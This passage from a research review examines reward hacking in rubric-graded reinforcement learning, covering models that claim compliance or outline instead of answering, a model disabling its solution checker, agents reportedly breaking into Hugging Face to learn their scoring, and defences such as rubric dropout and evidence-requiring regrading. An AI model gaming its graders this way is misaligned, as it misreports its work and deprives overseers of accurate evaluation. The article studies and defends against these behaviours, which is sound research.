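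To count such answers, Wang and colleagues flagged any response with at least five bullet points that began with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896, the rule flagged 42.6% of responses. Regrading with a requirement for evidence lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule flagged few of the distilled student's answers, and the student's scores hardly changed.

The search for compliance claims can miss unfamiliar wording and can flag an honest closing sentence after a complete derivation. The search for outlines can flag good practical advice, since instructions are the right answer to some questions. The flagged percentages therefore estimate how common certain kinds of text were, not how often the judge gave false credit. The falls in score are stronger evidence of false credit, although they depend on the judgement of the same model that made the original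 errors.

The students were also small. A larger student might be able to supply more of the required content, and so gain less from claiming to have supplied it. It might also make subtler claims that phrase matching would miss. Wang and colleagues did not test larger students or a stronger training judge, and either might change the results.

### Whether imitation planted the habit

Wang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned student learned to claim compliance from its teacher. A teacher told to maximize a rubric score might add compliance claims to otherwise good answers. The student would imitate those claims, and reinforcement learning would make them more common whenever the judge accepted them. The distilled student never copied whole answers, so it would have had less opportunity to learn to make such claims.

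The results fit the explanation that the teacher's answers shaped this habit. Both students had the same teacher, judge and reinforcement learning, but only the fine-tuned one made many compliance claims. Changing the teacher's instructions also changed the shortcut from compliance claims to outlines.

However, the two warm starts also differed in other ways. On health questions, the fine-tuned students produced a narrower range of text than the distilled ones and improved less during reinforcement learning. If the same was true on science questions, the fine-tuned student may have had fewer ways to raise its score by writing better answers, and so more to gain from empty claims. The most direct test of imitation would be to count the claims in the teacher's answers, remove them, and repeat the training. Wang and colleagues report no such test and present imitation only as a possible explanation.

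*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with computer code. The models had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, but could cheat by editing the program that checked the solution. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote example solutions, and the researchers kept those that passed the check. About 1.2% had passed by cheating.

Without these examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. When the researchers fine-tuned the other models on the examples first, several began to cheat within 100 steps, and two eventually cheated on more than 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

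The examples may also have influenced how the models cheated. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model nearly always disabled the check, as some of the examples did, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had seen no examples changed the target number instead. When Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples but kept the total number fixed, the three small models in this test started cheating later at a 5% share than at 10% or 20%.

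These results show that a few bad examples can establish a habit that reinforcement learning then amplifies, though the habit studied was cheating on code, not echoing. Filtering examples by score may not help, because the cheating solutions had passed the check. An answer that scored well because it claimed compliance could likewise pass a filter that kept only the teacher's highest-scoring answers.

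### Judges with a planted bias

Imitation may not be necessary if a judge rewards compliance claims reliably enough. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this with an environment called CHERRL, in which the researchers deliberately give the judge a known bias. One judge scores an answer against the rubric, and a second looks for a particular feature, such as self-praise. The policy's reward combines the two:

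reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers record both parts of the reward, so they can see whether it is rising because the answers are better or only because the policy is collecting the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on health questions from HealthBench and instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct. They tested four biases, which favoured certain words, a particular format, blessing phrases or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of dataset and bias.

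The table shows when this began, which the researchers dated to when the reward had diverged from the rubric score and the favoured feature had become common in the highest-scoring answers.

| Bias | Training questions | Step when exploitation began | Odds ratio at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
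| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

The self-praise runs are the most relevant to echoing. The researchers' definition of self-praise included declarations of compliance and closing remarks that the answer met the user's needs. The policy learned to praise itself even though the study reports no stage in which the policy imitated a teacher. Because the researchers guaranteed the bonus for self-praise, the result doesn't show how often ordinary judges reward it. Good answers that contained self-praise also received the bonus, so not every rewarded remark was an echo.

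During the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones (an odds ratio of 0.53), which may explain why self-praise took so long to spread. The rubric score therefore worked against self-praise at first, but not against features with a ratio near 1. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern firmly, but the Price equation would predict it. The same model produced acceptable self-praise in 95% of attempts when the researchers asked for it, so lack of ability was not the obstacle.

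The model's actual performance fell once it had learned to praise its own answers. On a separate instruction-following test, it scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. Of the planted biases, self-praise lowered scores the most on these two tests.

The researchers also built an AI agent to find when exploitation began, using training logs but not the separate rubric score. The agent compared answers from different training steps, looked for a suspicious pattern and then searched for when that pattern became common. The better of two versions put the start of self-praise at step 482 on VerInstruct and step 454 on HealthBench, both within six steps of the reference points. A simpler monitor, which examined a fixed sample of answers from each chosen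 step, was 146 steps early on VerInstruct and missed the problem on HealthBench. The change over time was an important clue because individual answers may look harmless.

A policy can learn to praise itself because the phrases earn rewards, without any notion of a judge. But some models do seem to learn to act on their graders' preferences. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They trained each version on invented documents about what its grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred, then gave it a task it could complete only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early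 version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also sided more with the grader on coding style. None of the tests involved rubric echoing, but a model with this tendency might be more likely to write whatever it expected a rubric to reward.

### False credit over the course of training

Mahmoud and colleagues measured false credit without separating compliance claims from other causes. The four training runs described earlier used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the policy and either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge.

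Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated how many of these new credits were false:

false share = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

For example, if a policy gains 100 points of new credit between two checks and all three reference judges reject criteria worth 65 of those points, the false share is 65%. Counting only new credit shows what training has recently added, while a total would also include errors from before training. *Rubric Dropout* uses a related measure, which the next section describes along with the paper's method.

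With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the false share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

Some of the increase under GPT-4o-mini may be a side effect of how it is measured. The policy writes a new answer at each check, and the judge makes some errors at random, so a few false credits will look new even if the policy has learned nothing. As real improvements become rarer, these errors make up a larger share of the new credits. This can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising long after the panel's had levelled off.

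The policy's results on HealthBench, an outside test graded by GPT-4.1, support the panel's findings. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450 while the training score kept improving. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

Larger policies also had the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave their answers higher scores, but the false share still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. This makes it less likely that only small policies exploit weak judges, but it doesn't show whether larger ones would do so by claiming compliance.

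### The self-internalization gap

Checking every answer with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. It measures how differently the policy writes with and without the rubric.

The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how likely the policy would be to write those same answers with the rubric and without it. Each likelihood is an average log-probability per token, where a value closer to zero means that the policy finds the text more natural:

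gap = (log-probability without the rubric) − (log-probability with the rubric)

Suppose the average is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, a gap of −0.3. If further training raises the average without the rubric to −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1. This means the policy has become more likely to write the kind of answer it writes with the rubric even when it can't see the rubric.

This comparison is useful only if the answers written with the rubric are good. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. Many criteria state the required facts, so seeing the rubric gives the policy a large advantage.

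Across the four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, near when the panel's scores peaked. The training judge's scores peaked at or near the end of every run, so the researchers could not have used them to tell when to stop.

The practical benefit was modest. In the three medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and different policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lowered the panel score by at most 0.13 percentage points compared with the best possible stopping point. Relying on the training judge would have lowered it by 0.45 to 1.81 points. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the method on a policy that mostly made compliance claims. The method could fail if such a policy made the same claims with and without the rubric, because the gap would then be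 small even though the answers were poor.

### Judges with and without the rubric

A panel with the rubric preferred the model trained under GPT-OSS-120B, while a panel without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The panels disagreed this way on 304 of the 432 medical questions on which a majority of each panel had a preference.

The trained model's answers included more of the rubric's items. Without the rubric, the panel rated them lower on everything except completeness, and the average overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89 out of 7.

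Length explains much of the difference. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. For a given question, longer answers tended to meet more presence-based criteria but not more absence-based ones. They also contained more false statements, mostly because they made more statements in total. The proportion of false statements was almost unrelated to how many presence-based criteria an answer met.

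The panel without the rubric was not entirely neutral, however. Its instructions were to penalize padding, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they favour the untrained model's shorter answers. A panel with no instructions about length might have disagreed less often with the panel that used the rubric.

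How far ratings fell still depended on the training judge. On medical questions, the overall rating GPT-5.4 gave without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after training under GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 points after training under GPT-OSS-120B. On science questions, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

The choice of rubric seems to matter too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the same untrained and trained models on HealthBench, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The two panels agreed on 58.5% of questions, compared with 27.8% in the original medical test. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, which may be why the rubric results matched the overall ratings more closely. But the questions also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra weight was responsible.

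## Hiding the rubric or changing it

Hiding the rubric is an obvious defence against echoing, because an author can't copy a rubric they can't see. It works best for criteria that state the answer. For example, an author who never sees the criterion about auto-ionization absorbing heat has to know the chemistry to get the 9 points.

Hiding criteria that describe the answer achieves much less, because the question often reveals them. Other criteria are easy to guess because they recur. *Rubric Dropout* points out that large training sets contain many generic criteria, such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized", that appear in the rubrics for many prompts. A model can also claim compliance without guessing any criteria, since "This response meets every requirement" suits any rubric. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the student model learned to claim compliance without ever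 seeing a rubric.

A hidden rubric also has to be protected from agents that try to find it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face seemed to have done so mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

### How much a leak can raise a score

Dietz, Li and colleagues (*Insider Knowledge*, 2026) measured what developers can gain from knowing an evaluation's secrets. They studied systems that search a document collection and write a report with citations. The judge, AutoArgue, uses a language model to check each sentence against a list of expected facts and whether the cited document supports it. The expected facts are questions with correct answers, so they work like answer-stating criteria.

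The test had 19 report requests and ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian. Human assessors read the relevant documents and wrote about 10 to 20 expected facts per request without help from a language model. This mattered because a system can often reproduce a list that a language model wrote, even if the list hasn't leaked.

The researchers built a system called Crucible, which drafts its own list of likely questions, finds sentences in the documents that answer them, and assembles the sentences into a report. They then gave it two kinds of inside knowledge:

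- **The judge's prompts.** Crucible ran its candidate sentences through the judge's own checks and discarded those that failed. Depending on the filter and the length of the report, the share of citations that the judge accepted rose by 18% to 33%.
- **The expected facts.** Crucible used the assessors' list instead of its own. The share of expected facts that its reports covered rose by 44% to 59%.

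With both, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 for coverage of the expected facts, facts per sentence, relevance of sentences and support for citations. The exact figures are provisional because a bug removed part of Crucible's instructions in these runs, and the researchers posted updated results separately.

These gains come from a leaked answer key, not from rubric echoing, because Crucible took its sentences from real documents, and they contained the facts. Dietz and colleagues do not regard the near-perfect scores as a real achievement. When they themselves compared two reports on one topic, they disagreed about whether the report written with inside knowledge contained more relevant facts.

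Later tests suggest that some of the gain exists only in the judge's scores. In one part of TREC 2025, a public evaluation of search systems, filtering citations with the judge's checks raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99. Different versions of the system all scored 0.97 or more. In another part, where people checked the citations, the scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks were different, but people found large differences in quality, while the automatic scores barely varied.

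Crucible also predicted some of the expected facts without a leak. For a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it predicted the assessors' question about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay one plaintiff. Hiding the rubric offers less protection when anyone who knows the topic would choose the same facts.

### The same model with and without the rubric

The most direct way to measure the effect of a visible rubric is to give a model the same questions with and without the rubric. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) did this with four models on RubricHub questions in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*. The table shows the average rubric scores.

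| Model | Medical, hidden | Medical, visible | Science, hidden | Science, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.0% | 71.0% | 31.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0% | 78.0% | 38.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6% | 89.8% | 47.1% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 91.6% | 51.5% | 83.6% |

Seeing the rubric raised scores by 31 to 46 percentage points. In both subjects, the smallest model with the rubric beat the largest model without it.

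*RuACT* (2026) includes a similar test on single criteria. The researchers picked 100 criteria that Qwen3-4B had failed in all eight of its answers to a medical question. When the model tried again without help, it met them 1.13% of the time. Adding the criterion to the prompt raised this to 91.25%, while adding generic instructions raised it only to 3.38%. The generic instructions differed in length from the criteria, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

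A model that sees the rubric can score higher by copying facts from it, by doing work it would otherwise have skipped, or by echoing it. Neither study separates these three causes. Lenient judging probably isn't the main explanation, because the strong judges used by Mahmoud and colleagues also gave high scores to answers written with the rubric, though even a perfect judge would credit a copied fact.

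A criterion can give away the answer, as one of the medical questions in *RuACT* shows. The question describes a man with a dangerously high level of ammonia in his blood and asks how his disease is inherited. The first criterion requires the answer "X-linked recessive", so a model that sees it can answer without diagnosing the disease. All eight of the untrained model's answers failed this criterion, and the one printed in full names the wrong disease and the wrong pattern of inheritance.

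Researchers could separate the causes by showing a model half of the criteria and scoring its answer on the other half, where copying would help much less. A result from the training runs in *RuACT* suggests the overall benefit might be smaller than the table implies. When the model was given up to three criteria that all eight of its ordinary answers had failed, its new answer beat the best of the eight on the full rubric only 44.9% of the time. The best of eight is hard to beat, but meeting the visible criteria also sometimes made the answer worse on others.

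### Rubric Dropout

Hiding the rubric from a policy doesn't stop reinforcement learning from finding out, by trial and error, which phrases earn points. If the criteria never change, a phrase that works once will keep working. *Rubric Dropout* therefore changes which criteria count at each training step:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the judge marks each one against the full rubric.
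2. The training program randomly chooses a fraction f of the criteria to ignore, but always keeps at least three.
3. It calculates the reward for all 16 answers from the criteria that remain.
4. At the next training step, it makes a new random choice.

The reward is the usual weighted average with one extra term:

reward = sum(m·w·s) / sum(m·w)

Here m is 1 for a criterion that counts at this step and 0 for one that doesn't. The list of these values is called a mask. As before, w is the criterion's weight and s is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met.

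All answers to a prompt have to be graded with the same mask because training compares them with one another. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, and two identical answers meet only the first three. If the mask for the first answer kept the first three criteria and the mask for the second kept the last three, the first would score 1.0 and the second 0, and training would favour the first even though the texts are identical.

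Dropout makes a shortcut's advantage less reliable, but doesn't reduce its average size relative to other ways of earning points. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 9 points because of a single 9-point criterion, and another leads by 9 points because of three 3-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both leads average 4.5 points. The first lead is always either 9 or 0, so its standard deviation is 4.5, while the second's is only 2.6. The paper suggests that this extra noise slows the learning of tricks that exploit a single criterion, but presents the idea as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

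By the same reasoning, dropout should do little against a general compliance claim. If the judge accepts "This response meets every requirement" as evidence for many criteria, the claim will earn points no matter which criteria remain.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a different benchmark and had a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the same answers. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. All figures except the peak scores are averages over steps 400 to 600. HealthBench-Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions.

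| Measure | HealthBench-Hard, no dropout | HealthBench-Hard, 50% dropout | ResearchQA, no dropout | ResearchQA, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference judge's score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Peak reference score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| False credits, as a share of criteria | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |
| Reward on training questions | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Dropout raised the reference scores with little change in the training reward. The false credits are criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected, counted as a share of all criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues measured them as a share of newly gained credit.

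Quality still declined with dropout, but more slowly. On ResearchQA, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The gap persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data. On HealthBench-Hard, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because too little of each rubric remained.

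Most of these results come from a single training run per setting, and one of the few repeated settings shows how much runs can vary. With 50% dropout, two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2 and 23.1 on HealthBench-Hard. The model without dropout scored 23.2, so dropout appeared to help clearly in only one of the two runs. The larger model's 1.9-point gain on the same benchmark could therefore be due to chance, but the 7-point gain on ResearchQA is more convincing.

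The study did not isolate echoing. Late in training, the answers written without dropout were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which resemble answer outlines, but the researchers did not count outlines or compliance claims separately.

### Dropping duplicate criteria together

Random dropout works less well when several criteria cover the same point. One RubricHub question is about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its criteria, worded slightly differently, require the answer to say that the injury becomes less common after about age 5. If dropout leaves any of the three in place, a sentence about age 5 can still earn points.

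If the program drops each criterion independently with probability f, the chance of dropping all r duplicates is f^r. Block dropout puts the duplicates into one group and drops or keeps the whole group, so the chance is f. With f = 0.5 and three duplicates:

independent dropout: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

block dropout: 0.5

The researchers form the blocks before training by linking criteria whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62. For the 8-billion-parameter model, block dropout scored 1.5 points higher than independent dropout on ResearchQA and 0.8 points higher on HealthBench-Hard. It also scored higher in the four reported comparisons with smaller models, but the result for the 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard depended on which runs were compared. Block dropout scored 2.8 points higher in the later pair of runs and 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair.

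### Rubrics revised during training

Dropout leaves a badly written criterion in the rubric, where it will count again at a later step. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this objection and proposes repairing rubrics before training starts. Other projects revise them during training, when the policy's answers show which criteria are easy to exploit.

*DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to write research reports, uses rubrics that change as the model finds new evidence and behaves in new ways. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, these changes include new rules against reward hacking that appears during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new criteria by comparing pairs of answers. *DRACO* (2026) generates criteria for each task at every training step and stops rewarding those that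 nearly every answer meets.

*EvoRS* (2026) describes a case similar to echoing. An AI system monitoring the training found that many answers contained word-count tags, placeholders or leftover template text, and that some of these answers still received high rewards. For role-playing tasks, the system tightened the criteria so that a required section needed substantive content as well as the right tag.

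More detailed criteria only help if they measure something worthwhile. When every answer meets a criterion, *RuACT* splits it into narrower ones. This let the reward distinguish between the answers in 88.9% of pairs, up from 65.9%, and raised its agreement with an independent judge of quality from 57.7% to 60.8%. When the researchers shuffled the narrower criteria as a control, the reward distinguished between the answers in even more pairs, 90.4%, but agreement fell to 53.6%.

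Revision can also go wrong if the rubric drifts towards whatever the policy already does. Fan and Yoon guard against this by keeping the original requirements fixed and changing only how the criteria express them. Such a revision could tighten the loosely worded criterion about the patient's location. Fan and Yoon accept a revision only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to the reference verdicts on separate cases and a check finds that the meaning hasn't changed. They also give more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that stop an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.

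The full method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary training under a fixed judge. Those gains can't all be attributed to revised rubrics, because the method also changes how the judge awards credit and adds a separate test of whether an answer contains the relevant facts.

### Separate rubrics for training and evaluation

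Developers can also train a model on one set of rubrics and test it on another. *Rubric Dropout* does this with test rubrics that share no criteria with the training rubrics, so a policy that has learned to satisfy particular training criteria gains no advantage from them on the test.

Changing the rubric isn't enough if the judge stays the same. In the medical run without dropout, GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy on HealthBench-Hard climbed to 72%, while Claude's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% and then fell. What the policy had learned about raising GPT-4o-mini's scores also worked on criteria it had never trained on, so the decline showed only in Claude's scores.

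A separate rubric can have the same omissions as the training rubric, so hiding or replacing criteria doesn't help with faults that neither rubric penalizes. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their trained medical model on HealthBench, using a panel of strong judges. On 33% of the questions where both verdicts were clear, the panel preferred the trained model when it had the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't.

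### Training without a judge

If no judge scores the answers during training, the policy can't earn a reward by misleading one. Rezaei and colleagues use the rubric to guide the model's writing instead of to grade it. Like Wang and colleagues, they use on-policy distillation. The student is given only the question, while the teacher is also given the rubric, but their teacher is a fixed copy of the student's starting model instead of a larger model.

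The researchers compared self-distillation with group-relative training on four models, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge during group-relative training. GPT-5.4 marked the results. Self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points on medical questions and 4.9 on science questions, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for training with a judge. These differences are too small to show that either method is better. For each model, self-distillation avoided about a million calls to the judge in the medical runs, but training with a stronger judge sometimes produced better results.

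Echoing could still spread even without a judge, because a teacher that sees the rubric may refer to it. Rezaei and colleagues worried that reasoning models would discuss the criteria in their working even when told not to, and that the student would learn to do the same. So they trained the student only on the final answer, which improved its scores by 2 to 4 points.

Whether distillation alone can replace reinforcement learning may depend on which judge marks the answers. When Wang and colleagues used their training judge, distillation alone scored lower than reinforcement learning alone on all three benchmarks. When they used GPT-4o-mini, which had to find evidence for each credit it gave, distillation scored higher on RubricHub science questions but not on the other two benchmarks. On the science questions, it scored 0.642 to reinforcement learning's 0.620 with the 3-billion-parameter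 model, and 0.705 to 0.651 with the 7-billion-parameter model.

### The case for openness

Hiding the rubric has drawbacks, especially when people write the submissions. Students use criteria to learn what good work looks like, and a student who knows that an answer needs a derivation can practise writing one. *RuACT* reports a loosely similar result for models. Even with 64 attempts per question, Qwen3-4B met only 21% of the criteria it had initially failed, but it usually met a criterion as soon as it was told what that criterion required. Some of that improvement came from criteria that gave away the answer, but an author may also leave something out because nobody asked for it.

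Hidden criteria can also be unreasonable. The rubric for the question about nursemaid's elbow requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and two medical names for the injury, each used at least twice. A student could give the correct age range, explain the cause in plain words, and still lose marks. To contest the grade, the student would have to know those criteria existed. The mother whose son was graded by Edgenuity had to infer its method from his results. A school would also need to see the criteria before it could correct them.

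A teacher can publish part of the rubric and hide the rest. Criteria that describe the answer without stating it can be public from the start, because students can guess most of them and hiding them does little to stop students from claiming to meet them. Criteria that state the answer can stay secret until after marking, and the teacher can then release them with the judge's verdicts so that students can check their grades.

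This is harder for a benchmark, because developers reuse the same questions and releasing the answer key would spoil later tests. Dietz and colleagues recommend sharing such tests through platforms that let researchers run experiments without seeing the hidden material. Other researchers can then repeat an evaluation, but a developer who disputes a score still can't inspect the expected facts behind it.

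## Requiring evidence and penalising restatement

Hiding or changing a rubric doesn't stop a judge from accepting an empty claim. To tackle that error more directly, developers can make the judge find evidence for each mark it awards, deduct marks for unsupported statements that the answer is good, or rewrite the criteria that such statements satisfy.

### Regrading with quotations

Wang and colleagues used regrading to measure how much of their fine-tuned student's score depended on compliance claims. They started with 4,096 answers from training step 600:

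1. Keyword and phrase matching flagged 3,082 answers that mentioned the rubric or vouched for themselves. The other 1,014 kept their original scores.
2. The same judge, Qwen3-32B, marked the flagged answers again. Its new instructions told it to give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone.
3. For each content criterion that it marked as met, the judge had to quote the supporting text.
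4. The researchers removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for content without providing it.
5. They combined the remaining credits using the original weights.

| Stage | Mean score of all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original marking | 0.8297 |
| After the judge's second marking | 0.4224 |
| After the quotation checks | 0.4040 |

The second marking accounts for about 96% of the fall, and the quotation checks account for the rest. Only flagged answers could lose marks, so the average loss per flagged answer was about 0.57.

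The judge could therefore recognize most of the empty claims once it had better instructions. However, the new instructions both told it to ignore claims and demanded quotations, so the scores don't show which change mattered more. Quotations may have helped even though step 4 had little effect, because a judge that has to quote a derivation may look for one, fail to find it and withhold the credit, which leaves nothing for the later check to remove. The original instructions had also forbidden explanations, so the judge may have benefited just from writing more than a list of verdicts. Marking the same answers once with only the instruction to ignore claims and once with only the demand for quotations would separate the effects of those two changes.

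Regrading may also have removed some deserved credit. The distilled student's few flagged answers lost roughly 0.3 each on average, either because they also contained false credits or because the second marking was too harsh. Determining which would require checking individual verdicts.

### Protecting good answers that describe themselves

Wang and colleagues' second procedure, in which GPT-4o-mini marks every answer, has several safeguards for answers that contain both real work and a compliance claim.

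GPT-4o-mini gives two verdicts on each criterion. The first is the verdict an ordinary judge would give, and the second excludes any credit that depends on a shortcut. The second verdict can withdraw credit only if the judge has classified the answer as a confirmed case of substituting claims for content, has high confidence, and lists the criterion as affected. If the classification is "ambiguous", the credit stays. An answer that includes a calculation of the pH of water and then a statement that the calculation was done should keep its credit, because the judge can quote the calculation.

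The judge receives the answer with numbered lines, and a script checks that each quotation matches the cited line exactly, including the punctuation. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't check whether a real quotation supports the criterion. For example, "The final Boltzmann distribution is derived" would pass the check if the answer contained those words, so the judge still has to recognize that the sentence is not a derivation.

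Some criteria, such as clear organization, have no single supporting line. For these, the judge may cite the whole answer without quoting it, so the script has nothing to check. A submission can also easily claim to meet such criteria.

Criteria with negative weights need separate treatment. One HealthBench criterion takes away 5 points if an answer about neck pain fails to advise seeking help for worsening symptoms. Marking this criterion as met lowers the score, so if the judge withdrew that verdict for lack of evidence, the answer would keep 5 points it should lose. Under the instructions, the judge must therefore never cancel a penalty because the text also looks like an attempt to game the rubric.

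These safeguards probably make the procedure lenient, since credit given in error stands whenever the judge is unsure. The procedure also takes more work than ordinary marking, because the judge must return two verdicts, a quotation and an explanation for each criterion. Wang and colleagues used both procedures only to measure results, not as training rewards, so their students had no chance to learn to get around them.

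### Scoring presence and support separately

Fan and Yoon made evidence part of the training reward. Their judge gives three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion. Satisfaction measures whether the answer fulfils the requirement, coverage measures whether the required information or action is present, and support measures whether the answer and the permitted sources back it up. The credit is the lowest of the three:

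credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

In the earlier example about check-ups, a lenient judge might give the answer 0.9 for satisfaction. But the answer never asks where the patient lives, and if the judge gives it 0 for coverage for that reason, the credit is 0. Coverage alone isn't enough either, because an answer that states the wrong sample size covers the topic but doesn't satisfy a criterion that requires the right number.

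The same judge gives all three scores, so if it wrongly treats a missing derivation as present, it could score that derivation highly on all three. Fan and Yoon therefore added a test that doesn't depend on the judge. Before training, they wrote multiple-choice questions about the facts a good answer should contain, and kept only those that a small reader model, Qwen3-1.7B, could not answer from the question and options alone. During training, the reader answers these questions using the policy's response, and the policy receives part of its reward when the reader is correct.

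This should work well against submissions that echo criteria which describe the answer without stating it. For example, "This response derives the pH at 50 °C" would not help the reader choose between 6.6 and 7.4. A copied criterion that states the answer would help, since it contains the fact. The reward also includes a factor for relevance, coherence and concision, which discourages padding because it can cut the rubric part by up to half.

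The measured benefit of the evidence checks was modest. Removing them, while keeping the reader's questions, lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard from 13.02 to 11.80 and a related model's score on a dental X-ray benchmark from 26.35 to 23.76. Without these checks, Dr. GRPO, a variant of group-relative training, scored 13.28 on HealthBench-Hard, slightly higher than the full method. Each result comes from a single training run, and the comparison measures accuracy, not how many false credits the checks prevented.

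### Criteria against self-evaluation

A simpler approach is to penalise self-evaluation in the rubric. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdvancedIF* while training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early experiments, the model had begun to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge into giving high rewards.

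The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. The first is "Did the model provide a clean response without any weird artifacts", with "very verbose self-evaluation" listed as an example of an artifact. The second is whether the response is complete, "so that the last sentence of the response is not cut off". This matters because the model sometimes kept evaluating and rewriting its answer until it ran out of space.

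He and colleagues report that the new criteria solved the problem, but they support this with examples instead of counts. In one, a teacher asks for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the extra criteria writes five jokes and stops. The policy trained without them introduces the jokes as ones "that meet your requirements" and adds a note after most of them explaining which instructions the joke satisfies. It then revises one joke and repeats the set until the text breaks off.

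The team also trained a better judge, using verdicts and explanations written by people. On a held-out set, its agreement with human verdicts, measured by F1, was 0.728, up from 0.515 for the original Maverick and about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. The evidence on self-evaluation is again a single example. Asked for a children's party invitation with only five exclamation marks, the policy trained with the original judge wrote "Total of 5 exclamation points used" and then rewrote the invitation repeatedly. The policy trained with the better judge wrote one clean invitation with no self-evaluation, but it still broke the instruction by using ten exclamation marks.

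A rule against self-evaluation can also penalize useful sentences. Some users ask a model to check its work or explain how a draft meets a brief, and a careful answer may report that a calculation passed a check. He and colleagues specify "very verbose" self-evaluation, which leaves room for a short remark, but the judge has to decide what counts as very verbose.

### When every criterion must hold

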